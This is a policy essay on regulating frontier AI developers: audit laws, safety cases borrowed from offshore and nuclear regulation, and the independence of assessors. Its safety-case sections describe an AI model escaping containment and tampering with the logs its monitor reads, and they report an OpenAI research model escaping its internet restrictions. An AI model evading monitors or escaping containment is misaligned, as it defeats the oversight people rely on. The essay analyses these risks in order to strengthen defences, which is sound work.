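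The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks. An auditor would check every year whether each developer had followed its own framework. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough.

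The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could fail this standard even if it kept every promise it had made. But the standard is hard to apply. Suppose an IVO expects a model to save 200 lives through better medicines, and estimates a 1 per cent chance that it enables an attack killing 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so the model passes. If the estimate were 3 per cent, the expected loss would be 300 lives and the model would fail. No current test can reliably distinguish a 1 per cent chance of such an attack from a 3 per cent chance, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

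### One finding in Illinois and in Brussels

Larch's auditor found two early approvals in eleven releases. Suppose Larch trains its own model above the American and European thresholds, sells it in both markets and has annual revenue of $2 billion.

In Illinois, the auditor will probably find the approvals, because the Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls. The approvals count as a deviation only if Larch's framework, or another duty in the same section of the Act, addresses approvals. If they do count, the auditor must decide whether the deviation is material, and could conclude that Larch substantially complied because it followed its rule in nine releases.

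If the finding stands, the auditor delivers the report containing it to Larch. Larch then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The officials can ask for access to the report, but Larch may redact that version too. The Act requires them to review incident reports but not audits.

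Only the attorney general may then sue under the Act. If a court treated the two approvals as separate violations, Larch could owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second, or 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue. The auditor must recommend improvements where there are material deviations, but the Act does not require Larch to adopt them or let the attorney general stop the next release. A small penalty may still matter to a company that cares about its reputation, and buyers and insurers can read the published version.

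In the EU, the finding might never become known. The Code requires companies to have outside evaluators test their models, but it gives those evaluators no general duty to read a company's approval records. The AI Office could demand those records, but it would first need a reason to look, such as an incident or a complaint from an employee.

Once it had the records, the AI Office would have to connect the approvals to a legal duty, most plausibly the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. It could then open a dialogue with Larch and accept binding commitments, or the Commission could request changes and, if necessary, restrict the model. A fine could reach 3 per cent of Larch's turnover, or $60 million, 15 times the Illinois figure. But the Commission may do none of this, and Larch could challenge a fine in court.

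The Illinois law is therefore more likely to produce this finding, but the EU has much stronger powers to act on it. An Illinois audit could help the AI Office because Larch must publish at least a redacted version, though neither law requires the auditor to send the report to the AI Office.

### The federal position

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give federal agencies access to new frontier models before release. Mollenkamp, who covers Congress for Roll Call, described these reviews as voluntary, so a company that expects an unfavourable review can decline to take part. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the order as a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security.

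Congress has not passed its own law on frontier developers. Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined independent audits with a three-year pre-emption of state laws about AI development, meaning federal law would override them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's frontier-model duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

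The ban drew opposition from both parties. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that companies would use the ban to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

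Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Its duties depend on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit against its own framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

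The bill would close several of the gaps in Illinois's approach. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The department and the US attorney general could read the unredacted version. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to state whether they were adequate. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report that within a week.

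The bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. A company that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The bill would also make any loss of control over a model a reportable incident, whether or not it injured anyone.

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

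The bill is less clear about what happens when a model's safeguards are inadequate but the danger is not imminent. The developer must answer the IVO's recommendations, and could pay a penalty for failing to answer or for misrepresenting what it had done. The bill itself does not penalise a developer that answers honestly but declines to make the correction. It leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when correction is compulsory, and those rules would determine whether developers had to act on most adverse findings.

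OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including its requirement for independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had endorsed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

### Whether state audits would survive

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets. Obernolte's office argued that a single standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses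 most.

This argument is fairly weak for frontier developers. The state laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. The main differences are the deadline for reporting incidents and the Illinois audit, and a company that met the stricter rule on each would have little trouble complying with both states' laws. Illinois also lets a developer comply through a federal law that the state has designated, provided that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

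The patchwork of laws could still grow. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has passed two laws about AI assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

The administration has also tried to restrain the states without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement asserting that some state AI laws are already pre-empted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to pre-empt state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's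 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Although the administration's legal authority is doubtful, its political pressure has had some success. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's, and the bill died there.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, which changed the prospects for pre-emption. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaces the FRONTIER Act's ban with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not yet released the full text at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that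 Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The original bill went to two House committees in July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A federal floor would protect the Illinois audit requirement only if a court or agency decided that Illinois law was more protective. That comparison could be hard under the July text of the federal bill, because each law would cover developers that the other leaves out. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. A company that had spent $2 billion but earned only $60 million over the same three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

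## Safety cases as a condition of permission

Under the laws described so far, a developer may release a model unless an official finds a reason to stop it. In Britain's offshore oil and nuclear industries, by contrast, an operator must persuade a regulator in a written safety case that its plant is safe before running it, and may then run it only as the case describes.

### Permission to run an oil platform

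In July 1988 a gas leak on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who ran the public inquiry, recommended that the owner or operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. This became law in 1992. According to HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) of the current regulations, operating an installation without an accepted case is an offence.

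In the safety case, the operator identifies what could cause a major accident and shows that it has controlled the risk. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a fire, an explosion or a loss of control over a well counts as a major accident if it had significant potential to kill or seriously injure someone, even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts loss of control over a model only if it hurts somebody. An independent verifier also checks the equipment, including software, whose failure could cause a major accident, but may not check anything it has been responsible for.

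HSE's specialists assess the case against published principles and raise issues that the operator must answer. An inadequate or late answer can delay the decision, according to HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2022). Once HSE accepts the case, the operator has to follow the procedures in it.

Until 2005 operators wrote a new case every three years. Now one case lasts for the life of the installation, and the operator revises it as things change. According to OEUK's *Health & Safety*, guidance from the offshore industry's trade body, a change in equipment or management is usually "material" if it alters the basis on which HSE accepted the case. The operator can't make a material change until HSE has accepted the revised case. Larch, by comparison, could delete its rule about early approvals and wait up to 30 days to tell the public.

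The operator initially decides whether a change is material, so it has an incentive to decide that it is not. HSE can challenge that decision, inspect a case at any time and order a revision, according to HSE's *Material change to a safety case*. Even if nothing has changed, the operator must review the whole case at least every five years and send HSE a summary, as HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains.

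Nuclear regulation is stricter still. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses each site under 36 standard conditions, and breaking one is an offence. The operator must use its safety case to identify the plant's safe operating limits, and must stay within them. It also needs ONR's consent for certain steps, such as restarting a reactor after a scheduled shutdown.

In 2018, inspections of a reactor at Hunterston B, in Scotland, found about 370 cracks in its graphite core. The limit in the reactor's safety case was 350. The operator, EDF, kept the reactor shut while it wrote a new case, and the regulator, ONR, did not allow a restart until August 2020, at first for about six months of operation. The burden of proof was on EDF, which had to show that the extra cracks weren't dangerous and lost more than two years of electricity sales while it did so.

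### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

No fire or explosion on a British offshore installation since Piper Alpha has killed as many people, but it is much harder to show that safety cases are the reason.

Britain changed several things at once after the disaster. HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the head of HSE's offshore division, set out plans for further legal reform alongside the new safety cases. Later regulations set separate standards for fire protection and well design. Engineers also improved equipment over the same decades, as they did in countries with other kinds of regulation.

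Major accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. Suppose that without safety cases Britain would have had an average of three major offshore accidents in 30 years. Even if safety cases had no effect, there would be a 20 per cent chance of one or none in that time. Having at most one major accident in 30 years is therefore weak evidence that the regime works.

The official reviews rely mostly on expert opinion. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the British government asked a panel under Geoffrey Maitland, an engineering professor, whether the same could happen in British waters. The panel concluded that the British system was on the whole robust and had important features that the American one lacked. HSE's 2020 review drew on internal data and on surveys, workshops and interviews with operators, safety representatives and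 regulators. It concluded that the 2015 regulations had maintained protection but had not specifically increased it. Those regulations only adjusted an existing regime, so the finding is little help in judging what safety cases achieved when Britain introduced them. The changes cost operators about £43 million, roughly £134,000 for each of the 320 installations.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, looked for better evidence and found that most papers gave opinions or explained how to write a safety case, without testing whether safety cases work. The argument for permission regimes therefore rests mainly on a plausible mechanism. An operator that has to explain how its plant could explode may notice something it had missed, and a regulator can stop it from operating if the explanation is poor. This works only if the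 people who write and read the safety case take it seriously.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers of this kind.

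Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He called the production of the actual safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

The trouble began because almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying, and thought the safety case only had to document this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards it had identified "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, a defence company that the ministry paid for independent advice, endorsed the work without checking it properly. The ministry's own team supervised both companies badly and accepted the result.

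Haddon-Cave thought that many other safety cases had the same faults. They were so long and obscure that the few serious hazards were hard to find among the trivial ones. Companies bought them from consultants who had never worked with the equipment, without asking the people who flew or repaired it. Auditors paid more attention to whether the writers had followed the right procedure than to whether the case was correct. After that, the document went unused. A case like this can be worse than none, because people who might have looked for the danger believe that somebody already has.

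He wanted to keep safety cases but proposed renaming them "risk cases", to remind authors what they were looking for. He wanted them to be short, written by the organisation that runs the equipment, and focused on the largest risks. The government also created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator independent of the teams that buy and operate aircraft.

Others have tried to change how safety case authors reason. Leveson argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that authors search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and record how they answered each one.

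These remedies have not removed the problem, even offshore. In an information sheet, HSE (2025) listed failures to comply with the safety case among the problems on installations, particularly late in their lives. It also said that verifiers often confirm only that the operator has carried out its checks, not that the equipment is in good condition. QinetiQ made the same kind of mistake, and an AI auditor could easily repeat it by confirming that Larch ran its tests without assessing whether the tests were any good.

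### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sorts the arguments a developer can make in a safety case for AI into four kinds. The developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops holding as models become more capable. The paper also suggests that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

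*Safety cases for frontier AI* divided a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It described how companies could use safety cases to make their own decisions and how governments could require them. It placed the burden on the developers of frontier systems, not on firms that build products with them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then helped to develop particular arguments in more detail. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues at the institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to contain untrustworthy models, describes a company that uses an AI agent internally and fears it will smuggle out data. A team of people acts as a hostile agent and tries to get past the controls. The safety argument then requires that the team attacked at least as well as the agent could, that the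 controls work as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. This demands more than showing that the team failed to get data out, and most published test results would not support it.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, after one of its research models escaped its internet restrictions and the company paused training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

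Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) described the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documents cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with their own estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument.

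Several of these rules address Haddon-Cave's criticisms. The people who run the training write the safety case, a colleague is assigned to argue against it, and it stays in use after approval. On paper, this is better than the process that approved the Nimrod. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI said it also required a safety review before either kind of use.

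In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thought that the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried them out, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also worried about the method of listing known risks and answering each in turn, which can miss risks that nobody thought to list.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with added safeguards and, for frontier models, no internet access. The first test came three weeks later, when METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Under OpenAI's guidelines, whether to pause again depends on whether these vulnerabilities could undermine the safety case, which only someone who has read the case can judge.

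### A short case and the objection that defeats it

Suppose Larch is training its next model in a sealed group of computers and wants to continue for four weeks. It fears the model will try to reach a computer outside. Larch decides it can accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that any one attempt succeeds before staff notice and stop the run.

| Part of the case | What Larch claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
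| Top claim | The run can continue, because an attempt to get out has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding unnoticed | The two sub-claims |
| Containment | At most 2 per cent of attempts get out | Testers tried 150 times to get out and failed every time |
| Monitoring | The monitor misses at most 2 per cent of attempts | Testers added records of 150 escape attempts to the activity logs, and the monitor caught them all |

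Both 2 per cent figures come from the rule of three (3 divided by 150). An attempt succeeds unnoticed only if containment and monitoring both fail, so Larch multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and gets 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, which is well within its limit.

A colleague writing the dissent then asks where the monitor gets its information. It reads the activity logs, which Larch stores inside the same sealed computers. A model that found a flaw serious enough to let it escape might also use that flaw to alter the logs, and the monitor would detect nothing unusual.

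This defeats the case, because Larch may multiply the two figures only if the failures are independent, and it has no evidence that they are. In the worst case, every successful escape also stops the monitor from detecting it, so the chance that both fail is 2 per cent, 20 times Larch's limit. The tests can't show whether the failures are independent, because nobody got out in the first test and nobody tampered with the logs in the second. Both sub-claims may still be true, but they don't establish the top claim, and a reader who checked only the test results would miss this.

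Larch could store the logs where the model cannot change them, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend, and then argue again that the failures are independent. Or it could test containment and monitoring together, so that it doesn't have to assume independence. It would then need about 3,000 attempts without an unnoticed escape to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and it has made 300 so far.

### What AI still lacks

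On an oil platform, HSE would refuse to accept Larch's case until Larch had repaired it. At an AI company, the managers who want to continue the run also decide whether the objection is good enough to stop it. OpenAI gives vetoes to its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist. Zvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, which would spread the power but keep it inside the company. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November can criticise its safety cases in public but can't reject them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only after an assessor had found the danger. A developer that merely failed to show its model was safe could carry on.

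A body that can refuse permission also needs to publish the standard it uses to decide. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House AI adviser, argued that the president's "voluntary" testing programme had already become compulsory licensing in practice. According to the essay, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few companies, and nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. Companies cannot write a safety case without knowing what they have to prove. HSE, by contrast, publishes the principles by which it judges a case.

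Britain has also set rough limits on tolerable risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE treated a yearly chance of death as intolerable if it was above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public exposed to industrial risk. On a platform with 100 workers, the first limit corresponds to an average of one death every ten years. Below these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For accidents that kill 50 people or more, HSE suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a single site.

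AI has no such numbers. California's definition of catastrophic risk also begins at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the law sets no limit on how probable such an event may be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, a definition that does not specify which risks are unacceptable. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. It has not specified the first level or how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Larch chose its own limit of 1 in 1,000 and could have chosen 1 in 50. Researchers can estimate a risk, but a legislature or regulator has to decide whether the public should bear it.

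Operating history is the hardest of these to supply. Offshore engineers can look up how often a type of valve has failed over decades of use. A frontier model may be only months old, and its developer is training it to do things its predecessor couldn't. Operating history can also mislead, as 30 years of flying did with the Nimrod, but without it an estimate such as Larch's depends on a few hundred tests and the testers' imagination.

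Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived, and that developing mature risk management through research alone could take decades. He preferred that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, and suggested that critics focus less on how rigorous the practices are and more on how often companies improve them. This is good advice for a company writing its first safety case, but a weaker argument against a permission regime, because a regulator can also start with rough requirements and revise them, and a company that revises its own rules can loosen them when a deadline approaches.

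A regulator could begin with containment, because testers can already attack a sealed group of computers but nobody can yet reliably test a model's intentions. The regulator could permit a few weeks of training at a time, much as ONR did for the cracked reactor, and require companies to report every escape attempt, including those a safeguard stopped. After some years of these reports, a safety case like Larch's could include real failure rates.

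## Choosing, paying and supervising the assessors

An audit or a safety case needs someone outside the company to check it, and in AI the company usually chooses and pays that person. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI assessors, called this a possible conflict of interest.

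### How the conflict works

The conflict can distort results even when every assessor is honest. Suppose three laboratories could test Larch's coding agent, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If an outsider picks one laboratory, the flaw goes undetected 30 per cent of the time. If Larch can hire all three and show its customers only the most favourable report, they won't learn of the flaw if any laboratory misses it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, if the laboratories' mistakes are independent.

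Testing laboratories also want repeat business. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities shopped for an agency that would approve them, which pressured competing agencies to be lenient. Weil, a law professor, expects competition between AI assessors to have the same effect.

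Weil accepts that assessors have some reason to be careful, because they could lose their reputations by being lenient. But outsiders learn which assessors are lenient mainly from accidents. If catastrophes are rare, a careless assessor may work for decades before anyone finds out.

In some industries, testing works well even though the manufacturer pays for it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, charges manufacturers to test their products. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want a test they can trust. A bank that buys Larch's agent is in a similar position, since it would suffer if the agent gave away its passwords. Hugging Face, by contrast, was not OpenAI's customer in the tests that led to the break-in. The conflict of interest therefore matters most for harm to people who aren't customers,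 which most of the frontier laws address.

Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors also depend on developers for access to future models, and may soften their criticism to keep it. This can happen even when an assessor charges nothing.

### Who else could choose and pay

A regulator could choose the assessor from a list of qualified ones and still have Larch pay. Larch could then no longer shop around, and assessors would not gain future work by pleasing Larch. The regulator would have to match assessors to the job, because a team that specialises in biological weapons may know little about stolen passwords.

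**Pooled fees.** All developers could pay into a fund that hires the assessors. A levy of 0.05 per cent on Larch's $2 billion revenue would raise $1 million, roughly the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. The fund's managers would need to be independent of the developers, who could otherwise have them stop hiring the industry's toughest critics.

**Public funding.** Governments could employ the assessors themselves. In January, Brundage and colleagues reported that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A public body doesn't need Larch's money, but it still needs access, which Larch can refuse if no law requires it. The public body's budget and freedom to publish also depend on politicians, who may want good relations with the industry.

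Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess them. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to assess accurately. American car insurers already fund crash-safety ratings for this reason.

This reason weakens as losses get larger and rarer. Suppose an insurer covers Larch for up to $500 million, and Larch has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. The insurer's expected cost from that disaster is only $50,000 a year, so it would not spend $300,000 on even the cheapest frontier audit to learn more about the risk. Weil recognises this problem and would keep public oversight of extreme risks. He would also make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

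Brundage and colleagues list most of these options but recommend none, because they found little evidence about how well the options work. Weil, who contributed to the paper, goes further than it does in his case for insurers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying assessors comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, run in collaboration with the regulator. The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors as before.

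Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

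Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the payment arrangements caused much of the false reporting.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a typical plant from cleaner than half of the others to cleaner than about 58 per cent. The improvement is modest, but few studies of auditing measure harm at all.

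The finding that assessors slant their reports in favour of whoever pays them probably carries over to AI, because it depends on ordinary incentives and not on anything specific to air pollution. The remedy is harder to transfer. The experiment changed four things at once, so a legislature that copied only the central fund could not expect the same result.

Back-checking also worked because Gujarat had a numerical limit and instruments that would give a second engineer roughly the same reading. In AI, a second laboratory could repeat Larch's 500 tests more easily than it could repeat a judgement about whether Larch's managers take safety seriously. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that broke the limit, whereas many reports on AI go only to the company. An experiment with hundreds of plants can't show what would happen among a handful of frontier developers and a few qualified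 assessors.

The lesson therefore carries over best to ordinary business software, where thousands of companies use similar tools and an assessor can calculate a definite number.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign.

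In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it, and employers decide whether their own tools do. An employer that posts no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be ignoring it. The researchers call this "null compliance". Employers' discretion may also explain the good ratios, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

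The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

Few rejected applicants can know that software rejected them, let alone that nobody had audited it, so it is unsurprising that few complained. For the same reason, an independence rule for auditors achieves little on its own. Employers in New York could skip the audit altogether, and the city seldom checked whether they had.

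### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state designation for expert assessors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor.

Under SB 813, an assessor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for choosing IVOs by 1 January 2028. It has to consider at least whether an applicant:

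- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain how it measures them;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free from the control of the company it assesses.

An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but does not stop Larch from hiring a different IVO next year. An IVO must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

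According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of SB 813 would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its system. A June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems and criteria for assessors. Legislators removed both provisions. California will therefore approve assessors without deciding what counts as safe, and two IVOs could use different standards for the same agent.

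AB 1405 covers a larger group. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who checks whether Larch follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires would probably have to register, but a laboratory that only measures what a model can do probably would not.

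Registered auditors must publish their procedures, with trade secrets removed, and keep their evidence for at least ten years. Each report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. The auditor may not have a financial interest that would impair its judgement, and may not audit its own earlier work. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a commentary on the White House Accord, raised the second problem. The Accord calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence means. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain if the rules favoured established professionals.

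The law partly restricts movement between auditors and developers. Someone who had major responsibility for the matter under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the developer before auditing it. Auditors may not seek or accept a job at the developer while the audit is under way, but they can apply as soon as it ends. An early draft of the law would have made them wait a year after the audit before joining the developer. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions.

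A larger weakness is that auditors give their reports to the company, and the agency does not routinely see them. The agency can investigate when somebody reports misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem. But Larch is unlikely to complain about an auditor that was too lenient, and its customers may never see the evidence. Legal protection for audit firm employees who report violations should help, but New York's experience is a reason to doubt that complaints will be enough.

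On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to meet some of the deadlines about a year early, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The second recommendation could fill the gap the legislature left in SB 813.

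### Other ways to supervise assessors

Other governments and standards bodies have also focused on whether assessors are competent and independent. Most have let companies choose their own assessors.

| Scheme | Who must meet the requirements | Who chooses the assessor | Who can remove an unfit assessor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California register | Auditors of controls needed to comply with state law | The company | Government Operations Agency | Compulsory from January 2029 |
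| California IVOs | Assessors who want the designation | The company | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act IVOs | Assessors of very large developers | The developer | US Commerce Department | Bill |
| EU notified bodies | Outside assessors of some high-risk systems | The provider | National authorities | In law, though the main duties on providers start in December 2027 or later |
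| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify how organisations manage AI | The organisation | The body that accredited the assessor | Published in July 2025 |
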